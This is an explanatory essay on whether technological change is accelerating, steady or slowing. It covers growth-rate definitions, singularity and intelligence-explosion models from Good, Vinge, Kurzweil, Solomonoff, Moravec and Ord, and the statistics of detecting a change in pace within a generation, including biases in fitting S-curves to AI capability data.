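# Is technological change accelerating, steady or slowing, and how could we tell within a generation?

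## What it means for technological change to speed up, hold steady or slow down

Technological change is the improvement of the tools, methods and knowledge with which people make things and solve problems. Writers have disagreed about its pace since at least the 1950s. Some think the pace keeps rising, and a few of them expect the rise to end in a break with all earlier history, which they call the singularity. Others think the pace is steady or falling, arguing that people have already made the easy discoveries. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about what "pace" means.

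An early answer would be far more useful than a late one. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, a post by an American think tank on innovation policy, equates technological change with economic growth, on which a country's competitiveness and economic health depend. Public debt is one case where an early answer would help. According to a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, if the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts were right, the debt Americans feared they were piling up would look trivial by 2040. The post also raised the question of how anyone would know that the economy was heading for much higher growth before it had almost arrived. Thirty years is a sensible limit for an answer, because pensions, careers and government bonds run about that long, and whoever asks the question at the start can still check the answer at the end.

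### The three paths

Quantities such as output per hour of work or computations per dollar can represent technology. The level of such a quantity, A, is its value at a given moment. Its growth rate, g = (dA/dt)/A, is the percentage by which A rises per year. Technological change speeds up if g keeps rising. It holds steady if g stays about the same, which means A grows exponentially. It slows down if g falls, whether or not A keeps rising.

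A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 2% a year reaches 181 after thirty years and doubles after about 35. The table compares it with two others whose growth rates also start at 2% but drift by one percentage point over the thirty years.

| Path | Growth rate, year 1 to year 30 | Level after 30 years | Units added in year 30 | Shape on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2% to 3% | 210 | 6.1 | Bends upward |
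| Constant-pace | 2% throughout | 181 | 3.6 | Straight line |
| Slowing | 2% to 1% | 156 | 1.5 | Flattens |

After one generation the levels are still fairly close, with the accelerating quantity only about 16% ahead of the steady one. If the same drifts continue for another thirty years, the accelerating quantity reaches about 590, the steady one 330 and the slowing one 180. People would like to detect the difference in the first generation because most of it arrives in the second.

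The last column refers to a way of drawing graphs. On an ordinary scale, equal heights stand for equal amounts, and accelerating and constant-pace growth both curve upward, which makes them hard to tell apart by eye. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1 to 10. The slope of the line then corresponds to the growth rate, and a change of pace appears as a bend.

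Acceleration in this sense is a modest claim, and similar terms describe stronger ones. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls growth super-exponential when it eventually overtakes every exponential, which requires g to rise past every fixed value. A growth rate that rises from 2% to 5% and stays there would transform an economy, but the growth would not be super-exponential. Singular growth is a stronger claim still, because the quantity must reach infinity at a finite date, as it does under hyperbolic growth in some economic models.

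The logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling K. Its equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, and dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = k(1 − A/K). The growth rate falls from the start, but at first by amounts too small to detect. When A is 1% of the ceiling, g is still 99% of its starting value k. The units added per year keep increasing until A is halfway to the ceiling, by which time the growth rate has halved. Throughout the lower half of the curve, progress is therefore speeding up if measured in units added per year, but slowing down if measured by growth rate.

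### How one curve gets two descriptions

Steady exponential growth causes the same disagreement in a milder form. At 2% a year, the quantity in the table gains 2 units in the first year and 3.6 in the thirtieth, so its growth is accelerating when measured in units but steady when measured in percentages. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives the example of the internet, which went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and the effect was conspicuous, although the number of nodes had doubled every year in both periods.

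Kurzweil's "law" combines two claims that belong on different paths. The first is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would fit into 25 years. (With a fixed ten-year doubling it would take about thirty, but Kurzweil also has the doubling time shrinking.) If the yearly amount of progress doubles every ten years, the accumulated total settles into growth of about 7% a year, which is the constant-pace path despite the word "accelerating" in the law's name. The second claim is that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. To support it, Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Those are growth rates of 26%, 41% and 100% a year,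 so this claim belongs on the accelerating path. The idea of an exponentially growing growth rate is coherent and can be wrong only as a matter of fact, so ITIF seems too quick to dismiss exponential acceleration as nonsense.

Short records also make it hard to tell exponential growth from linear growth. Kurzweil points out that a brief stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line, and that people extrapolate the straight line. At 2% a year, even a human generation is brief in this sense. A quantity that starts at 100 reaches 181 after 30 years, and a straight line between those two points is never more than about 6 units from the true curve.

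The choice of scale can also change the verdict. Ord's example is chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, adjusted by some arbitrary constants. The odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose a chess program climbs steadily from 2,000 to 2,400 points in ten years. Measured in Elo points, it improves linearly and its annual percentage growth falls from 2% to 1.7%, which puts it on the slowing path. Measured by its odds against an opponent of fixed strength, the same program improves tenfold, at a steady 26% a year, which puts it on the constant-pace path. Ord complains of papers that report chess programs as improving "only" linearly when they could equally have headlined exponential improvement.

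How much this matters depends on the kind of scale. Squaring a quantity doubles its growth rate but doesn't change whether that rate is rising, steady or falling, so tracking a transistor's width or its area gives the same answer. Taking a logarithm can change the answer, as it does with Elo. A percentage growth rate also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Output per hour and computations per dollar have one, but the zero of the Elo scale is a convention. For many measures of AI capability, nobody has settled which scale is the natural one, and Ord doubts that there is always a right answer.

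Even with sound scales, the answer depends on which quantity is measured. When ITIF's post appeared in the early 2010s, computing power was still growing exponentially, while patents were growing much more slowly. Energy use typically grew exponentially at first and then departed from that trend, and output growth had been weak. Anyone judging whether technological change is speeding up has to specify a quantity, because "technology" has no single level from which to compute a single growth rate g.

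### Where the question came from, and what "singularity" means

The modern form of the question goes back to a private conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In his one sentence on the conversation, Ulam did not record which quantity they had in mind, or whether they meant a rising growth rate or just larger and larger changes.

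A few years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he supposed that once one ultraintelligent machine existed, such machines would design all the later ones. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not.

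In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge read von Neumann as describing normal technological progress, but thought the essence of the singularity was greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil later proposed his law of accelerating returns, which drew on trends going back to the first living cells.

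Vinge cites Gunther Stent, who had instead predicted an end of progress. ITIF reports that some notable academic economists think the easy advances are used up and new breakthroughs will take much more work.

"Singularity" can refer to three different events. In mathematics, it is the point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach that point; the usual view is that the model stops fitting first. Some quantities could become infinite without much consequence. For example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Vinge's singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he describes in his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The third is a sharp upward break in economic growth,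 for which the economist William Nordhaus has devised statistical tests. Kurzweil's version is closest to this one. He describes a rupture in human history in which growth rates are extraordinarily large but finite.

Evidence about one of these events may have little bearing on another. Superhuman machines could arrive after thirty years of ordinary 2% growth, and growth could accelerate without them. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted believers in a singularity into schools by their arguments. The Accelerating Change school, which the discussion site LessWrong associates with Kurzweil, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth and typically exponential curves. A long run of falling growth rates would therefore count heavily against it. The same run would be much weaker evidence against the Intelligence Explosion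 school, associated with Good, because its argument rests on what a machine could do once it existed.

### Human generations and rounds of a feedback loop

"Within a generation" is also ambiguous. A generation ordinarily means about thirty years. In the study of AI, it can mean one round of a feedback loop in which an AI system helps build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he took from fields such as population studies, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. For humans, this is roughly the same as the ordinary meaning.

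For AI, the length of a round of improvement varies widely. Ord estimates that a round takes seconds if the system only redesigns the software wrapped around it, months if it improves the main stage of training, and decades if it has to help invent a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the loops in a similar order, from training new models at the short end to building chip factories at the long end. If a round takes six months, sixty fit into a human generation of thirty years. If it takes twenty years, only one does, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

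The generation time also differs from the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A loop that takes one year and doubles its output has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two years and quadruples it.

### What makes an indicator a leading one

A leading indicator is a measurement that should change before the outcome it is used to predict. There must be a causal reason for it to change first, and it must behave differently depending on whether technological change is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. The growth rate of the whole economy cannot be a leading indicator of an economic singularity, because the singularity is itself a break in that rate.

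Vinge made an early attempt to list signs that the singularity was coming. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and new ideas to spread ever faster. He recalled that when he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become commonplace, but by 1993 the lead time seemed closer to eighteen months. He admitted that this might only show his own imagination failing with age, which limits its use as an indicator. If the singularity was not going to happen, he wrote, the performance curves of computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. This is a much better indicator because it specifies a quantity, a direction, a date and a cause, so a reader in 1993 could have checked it later.

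Few indicators both register change early and cover much of the economy. Output per hour covers the whole economy, but ITIF notes that an invention can take years or decades to spread to businesses and households; inventors had built electric cars a century before the cars gained even a modest share of the market. Patents come much earlier, but many never affect anything, and their number also rises when companies patent more for defensive reasons. Computing power is easy to measure and responds quickly, but a small increase in it can add enormous economic value at some points and hardly any at others.

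## Why signs should appear before a singularity, and why they might not

People expect early signs because of a growth model that economists and futurists share. Its equation is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of technology, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly technology contributes to its own improvement. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^(r−1), so r determines which of the three paths technology follows. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. For example, A grows as the square of time when r = 1/2, and by the same amount every year when r = 0. If r is 1, the growth rate stays at k. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date.

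Whether r could exceed 1 depends on how research works. Ord starts from a theory of the economist Charles Jones, in which dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r equals 1 − β and growth slows. But suppose AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A is their efficiency. Doubling A then also doubles the research labour, so r becomes 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

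Capital can have a similar effect. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model in which better technology raises output, and part of the output pays for more research equipment. Growth in this model can become explosive with a constant population, even if neither past inventions nor capital could make it explosive alone. Sandberg also notes that published growth models often exclude r above 1 because economists regard infinite knowledge as impossible. He thinks this goes too far, since a model can fit present growth well and fail only close to the infinite point. Such a model could still be useful for early warning, which depends only on the years before that point.

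### Fifty years of notice

If r = 2 and A becomes infinite at date t*, then A = 1/(k(t* − t)). The growth rate is g = 1/(t* − t), which is 1 divided by the number of years left until t*.

An economy on this curve that grows 2% a year has 50 years left before the singularity. Thirty years ago it had 80 years left and was growing 1.25% a year. In thirty years it will have 20 years left and will be growing 5% a year. Its size is inversely proportional to the time left, so it grew 1.6-fold over the last thirty years (80/50), an average of 1.57% a year, and will grow 2.5-fold over the next thirty (50/20), an average of 3.05% a year. Growth rates in this section compound continuously unless otherwise noted.

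This is the main argument for comparing one human generation with the next. Anyone who expects a singularity of this kind in fifty years should expect growth to have sped up already within living memory, and to average nearly twice as much over the next generation as over the last. People can check both claims with twenty years left before the predicted date.

For other values of r above 1, the number of years left is 1/((r − 1)g). Every row of the table assumes 2% growth today.

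| r | Years until A is infinite | Rise over the last 30 years | Rise over the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | 2.04-fold | 1.69-fold |
| 1 | Never | 1.82-fold | 1.82-fold |
| 1.1 | 500 | 1.79-fold | 1.86-fold |
| 1.5 | 100 | 1.69-fold | 2.04-fold |
| 2 | 50 | 1.60-fold | 2.50-fold |
| 3 | 25 | 1.48-fold | Infinite in year 25 |

With r = 1.1, two successive generations look almost the same, but the singularity is also five centuries away. The nearer the singularity is, the more the generations differ, which makes the difference useful as a warning.

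### Machines that speed up their own improvement

The fifty years of notice depend on the feedback already being at work and on growth being as slow as 2% a year. Models of machines that improve machines usually drop both assumptions.

Ord describes a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then computers take over the research. The next doubling still takes two years, but it makes the researchers twice as fast, so the one after it takes one year, the following one six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite four years after the takeover. Data from before the takeover show only steady exponential growth. The first doubling to take less than two years ends three years after the takeover, when only one year remains.

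Solomonoff's full model starts more slowly. In Sandberg's account, the research community is a constant number of people plus the machines bought with a steady budget, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the community's size. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first. If one year's budget initially buys machines equal to the whole human community, the singularity comes between four and five years later. If it buys a tenth as much, the wait is about 11 years, and if it buys a hundredth as much, a little over 21. In the slowest of these cases, it takes about 15 years for the doubling time to fall from four years to two.

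The roboticist Hans Moravec later modelled how people and computers together add to knowledge. When people work alone in his model, knowledge grows linearly and computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, so computing power follows Moore's law and doubles at regular intervals. When computers also contribute to knowledge, the model ends in a singularity. If computing power normally doubles every two years, its growth rate is only 3% above normal ten years before the singularity, 14% above with six years left, a third above with four years left, and twice the normal rate with two years left. Signs do appear, but most of them come in the last few years. Moravec thought it far too optimistic to assume that computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, but he found that milder assumptions also led to a singularity.

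### The symptoms Vinge proposed to watch

Vinge believed that people could see the singularity coming. In notes for a conference on applied AI, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he judged that what the run-up would look like was a "more tractable question" than what life would be like afterwards. Half a year later, addressing librarians in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2011), he called the run-up "something we can track" and expected it to disrupt almost every occupation, including those most important to progress.

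In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing professionals to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each, rather than rely on any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed other symptoms besides the automation of higher-level jobs and the faster spread of ideas. He expected the old predictions of technological unemployment to come true, as truly productive work fell to an ever smaller elite. Science-fiction writers already found that their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable sooner and sooner, and he thought other creative people would run into the same problem. He reported that comic-book writers were already worrying about how to draw spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce everything visible.

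Vinge's essay "Signs of the Singularity" closed *The Singularity*, a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum by Zorpette, Horgan and others (2008). In it he pointed to the exponential improvement of hardware, which he expected to continue as long as programmers could use the extra power and so sustain demand for it. He also borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's image of a shoreline between the tasks machines can do and the tasks only people can do. The human-only tasks had once formed a continent, but by the end of the 1900s they were an archipelago. Vinge suggested asking whether any of the remaining land was safe from further flooding.

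Vinge's two talks of 2005 also covered signs that the singularity was not coming. At USENIX he listed software that grew more bloated with less and less payoff, and huge software projects that failed. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, added hardware demand failing to keep up with Moore's law. Both talks included a half-joking law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software is proportional to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Under this law, software would improve only linearly even if hardware kept improving exponentially, which puts software on the slowing path. Vinge expected simple, large structures such as memory chips to keep improving after other hardware levelled off, so a record of memory prices alone could mislead.

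Signs that a singularity is not coming are better tests than signs that one is approaching. Machines can take over new tasks every year while the growth rate stays at 2%, so we can't use this to tell whether change is accelerating, steady or slowing unless we measure how fast it happens. Weak demand for better hardware is much harder to reconcile with acceleration, because it removes the money that pays for the next round of improvement.

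### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

In the power-law model, unlike other models, every curve whose growth rate keeps rising reaches infinity at a finite date, so acceleration and a coming singularity are the same thing. Ord shows that this results from the equation's form.

He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to become infinite. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from today's level to infinity. If f(A) stays positive and the integral is finite, there is a singularity. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1 divided by today's level, which is finite.

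For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite. Growth is still super-exponential, because the growth rate, log A, rises without limit. A grows as a double exponential, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord gives a family of such functions, beginning with A log A and then A log A log(log A), each faster than the last and none of them singular. Raising the last factor in any of them to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

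Growth of this kind requires f(A) to fall into a very narrow zone, but Ord argues that this could happen because A and log A could come from different sources. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other, their total productivity is proportional to A log A. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil made the same argument about networks. When the internet has twice as many users, he said, it serves twice as many people but is not twice as valuable to him. Kurzweil preferred A log A partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. His model assumes that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg questions this assumption, pointing out that the singularity would return if more knowledge also led to more resources.

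### Feedback in rounds

Ord's more important objection is that a differential equation treats feedback as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord therefore models progress in discrete rounds. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds fit between now and any future date, and each adds a finite amount. Even f(A) = A², which causes a singularity in continuous time, gives only double-exponential growth. With f(A) = e^A, A grows much faster, as a tower of exponentials that gains a level each round, but it is still finite at every date. A singularity is also impossible if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

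For A to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite sum, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. Ord proved that there is a singularity if and only if the generation times meet the Zeno condition and A grows without bound from round to round.

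Both conditions must hold, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity despite the very fast growth. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity. Solomonoff's toy model meets both conditions, because each doubling of speed halves the time the next round takes. Moravec found a similar threshold. A singularity follows if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

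Ord therefore recommends tracking how long each round of improvement takes, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it. Tracking the doubling time is not enough, because it can shrink towards zero while every round still takes a year, if each round brings a larger improvement than the one before. Ord doubts that the length of a round can approach zero, because the shortest loops, in which a system redesigns only the software around a fixed model, improve too little of the system to continue for long on their own.

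If the generation time reaches a floor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3:

- In phase 0, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its minimum, and growth is again exponential but much faster.
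- In phase 3, AI approaches some ceiling and its growth rate falls, as on a logistic curve.

An observer would therefore see all three paths in turn, and only phase 1 would look like acceleration. Even in phase 1, the growth rate would rise more slowly towards the end. If the sequence took ten years, a comparison of thirty-year averages would show a large jump but not the separate phases.

### What a stretch of data can establish

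A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, compounded monthly. Many people would read the first three months as the start of a singularity, but the continuous version of the curve, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, is finite at every date.

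The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, gives a more direct check. On any hyperbola from the power-law model, it falls by the same amount in every period until it reaches zero. In the fifty-year example, 1/g was 80 thirty years ago, is 50 now and will be 20 in thirty years. In Ord's example it goes from 10 to 5 to 3.3, so the fall is already slowing. A hyperbola through the first two values would have become infinite in the third month.

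The check is much harder over a generation, because different curves can fit the same past data. Suppose the growth rate was 1.25% thirty years ago and is 2% today. It could have risen along a hyperbola, by a constant percentage each year (as under A log A), or by a constant amount each year (as in Ord's monthly example).

| Rise in the growth rate | Rise in level, last 30 years | Rise in level, next 30 years | Growth rate in 30 years | Growth rate in 50 years |
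|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with r = 2 | 1.60-fold | 2.50-fold | 5.0% | Infinite |
| Constant percentage | 1.61-fold | 2.15-fold | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Constant amount | 1.63-fold | 2.04-fold | 2.75% | 3.25% |

All three curves accelerate, but only one leads to a singularity. After thirty years of records, their levels differ by less than 2%, a gap that noise in real data could easily hide.

More detailed research data wouldn't remove the difficulty. Economists can try to measure returns directly, as the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. In the power-law model this figure equals r, so a value above 1 would imply a singularity. But under A log A the figure is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 whenever A is above 1, and no singularity follows. Returns could also stay below 1 for as long as anyone has measured them, then rise to 2 at some higher level of A and stay there, which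 would produce a singularity. A singularity requires the integral of 1/f(A) up to infinity to be finite, and a finite record covers only some of the levels of A in that integral.

Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

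The choice of scale matters less here than it did for chess ratings. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so a true singularity appears on both linear and logarithmic scales.

Despite these results, comparing generations can still show whether growth has become faster, and this takes only a sound measure and enough data. But concluding from faster growth that a singularity is coming requires assuming something like the power law.

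### Singularities with little warning

The comparison also cannot detect feedback that has not begun. In the model in Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), human engineers of constant intelligence improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it matches them. AI then takes over the engineering, and the equation for its growth becomes dA/dt = kA². In Kendiukhov's example, processor performance stands in for AI, doubles every 18 months, and has to rise a hundredfold to match the engineers. That takes about ten years, during which growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The singularity follows about 2.2 years later.

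In the last stage, as in the fifty-year example, the time left equals 1 divided by the growth rate, but processor performance grows at about 46% a year, not 2%. A fast-growing technology may be the first to show a change, but it also leaves less time to react. If Kendiukhov has underestimated the distance to human level by a factor of ten, the singularity comes five years later, but the warning period does not get longer.

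Kendiukhov accepts that the present trend can't reveal which equation will apply after the takeover, because a suitable k makes any steady growth rate fit. He hopes the switch will be gradual. AI might become better than people at designing chips while it is still worse than them overall, and the line would then start to bend before the threshold. This seems more realistic than a sudden handover, and Moravec's model gives an idea of how gentle the early bend could be.

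A threshold can matter even if no technology accelerates. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays the same. People are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so they see little progress until the machines cross the fairly narrow human range and exceed it. Sandberg also summarises an economic version by Hanson. As long as intelligent machines cost more than workers, firms buy ordinary computers, which tend to raise the demand for skilled labour. Once the machines are cheaper, they replace workers, and the economy's growth rate rises at least tenfold within a few years. Growth statistics would show almost no sign of this beforehand, but the price of machine labour relative to wages would have been falling for years.

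Vinge's "hard takeoff" allows the least time for signs to appear. In his September 2005 talk, he described a transition that might take less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". Any precursors would resemble those of an avalanche or an earthquake. In a passage from his 2008 essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, a research group tries variants of a general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. Vinge took this possibility seriously because malicious software such as the Slammer worm had shown how fast code can spread, and because early humans had changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

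Both reasons are weak. A worm copies something that already exists, which is much easier than inventing something better. The rise of humans is evidence for a large jump in the pace of change, but it took far longer than 100 hours. Ord's analysis adds a practical obstacle, because only the shortest feedback loops could complete many rounds in 100 hours, and he expects those to run out of improvements quickly. His theorem still allows a hard takeoff. A loop that takes one hour and improves a system by 10% each time would make it almost 14,000 times better in 100 hours, without a mathematical singularity.

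People may also disagree about whether a singularity has happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that people might not notice one. In his 2008 essay, Vinge wrote that this was most likely if humanity, with its networks and databases, gradually became a superhuman being, since there might then be no explicit evidence that such a being existed.

Growth data can still test one kind of singularity, the kind that grows out of the process already driving technology and the economy. If growth fails to rise for a whole generation, a hyperbola with r = 2 and fifty years to run is no longer credible. But the same result would be little evidence against a singularity that starts only after a threshold is crossed. Sandberg likewise doubts that historical records can support or refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, because they are relevant only if the process is already under way. To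 detect a threshold, we would have to measure the loop itself, such as the cost of machine labour, the time each round takes, and the share of research that machines do. In Moravec's model, with computing power normally doubling every two years, machines do about 3% of the research ten years before the singularity, a quarter of it four years before and half of it two years before. That share doubles every two years, even while the overall growth rate has barely moved.

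## How much data it takes to tell the three paths apart

Growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to the long-run pace of technology, such as recessions, wars and bad harvests. The economy can therefore grow faster in one generation than in another by chance. To test whether the long-run pace changed, statisticians compare the difference in growth between the two generations with the differences that chance alone would usually produce.

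### Testing two thirty-year periods

The test has five steps:

1. Work out the growth rate for each of the sixty years.
2. Average the rates in each thirty-year period, and subtract the earlier average from the later one.
3. Measure the scatter, s, which is the standard deviation of the yearly rates around their own period's average.
4. Calculate the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of the error that luck puts into it. If the years are independent, it is s × √(1/30 + 1/30).
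5. Divide the difference by its standard error. If the growth rate never changed, the answer would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so an answer outside those limits counts as a detection.

Suppose that growth varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This is a round number, not an estimate for any economy. Each average then has a standard error of 0.37 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.52 points, so a measured difference must exceed 1.01 points to count. A true difference of 1.01 points would be detected only half the time, because random variation lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 1.45 points, or 2.8 standard errors.

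With one more generation of data, the previous section's hyperbolic path with fifty years left would barely meet this requirement, because its average growth rises by 1.49 percentage points between the last thirty years and the next thirty. The table compares this path with a fall in average growth from 2% to 1%, and with the two gentler accelerations from the previous section.

| Change between the two generations | Difference in average growth | Chance of detection, independent years | Chance of detection, correlated years |
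|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with r = 2 | +1.49 points | 82% | 56% |
| Fall from 2% to 1% | −1.00 points | 49% | 30% |
| Growth rate rising by a constant percentage | +0.96 points | 46% | 27% |
| Growth rate rising by a constant amount | +0.75 points | 31% | 19% |

The last column assumes that good years tend to follow good years, with a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next. Thirty such years carry about as much information as sixteen independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.70 points, and the difference needed for an 80% chance of detection to about 2 points.

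Failing to detect a change is not evidence that the pace held steady. If the two averages in the illustration were equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from −1.01 to +1.01 points, so growth could have risen from 2% to 3% or fallen from 2% to 1%. Only a narrow interval around zero supports the constant-pace path, and getting one takes more data than detecting a large change.

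### A ceiling that early data cannot locate

Slowing is even harder to detect if it follows a logistic curve, on which a quantity A with ceiling K grows at the rate k(1 − A/K). When A has reached a quarter of its ceiling, the growth rate is only a quarter below k. Suppose k is 2% and A is at that point today. Growth then averaged 1.60% over the last thirty years and will average 1.38% over the next thirty. The test in the illustration would detect this difference about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm, so anyone looking at such a record would probably call the growth exponential.

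Forecasters often try to fit the whole curve instead and estimate the ceiling K from it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that this usually fails because, while A is small, the damping factor 1 − A/K is close to 1 whatever K is. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k but almost no information about K.

Three exact measurements would determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster knew that the curve was logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe another family of S-curves, whose damping factor stays at exactly 1 until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling. Growth is purely exponential up to that point, so a forecaster could not work out the height of the ceiling before then, even with unlimited, error-free data.

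They also ran a simulation with a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. They drew five noisy points from before the midpoint, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These averages overstate the method's accuracy, because they had limited the ceiling to between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and they warn that a single estimate is much less certain than the average of 500. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise finds an extremely wide confidence region for a logistic ceiling estimated from early and middle data.

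The uncertainty in a fitted S-curve depends on how much of the curve the data cover and how noisy they are. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes a study that fitted S-curves to 35,000 simulated records and tabulated the expected uncertainty for each combination of coverage and noise. The survey also notes that some forecasters don't trust any estimate of the final level made before the curve's midpoint.

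The errors also tend to go in one direction, with the midpoint too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that curves fitted before the true midpoint tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the true midpoint arrived. Oil forecasts have erred in the same way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

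This makes some recent AI forecasts hard to interpret. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems up to 2023. They concluded that the current wave would grow fastest around 2024 and decline around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation came along. The 2024 midpoint falls one year after the data end, where the bias would put it whether or not AI was about to slow down.

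METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest system in the data. Their curve has much smaller errors than METR's exponential, but they admit the comparison isn't fair. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the newest and largest values.

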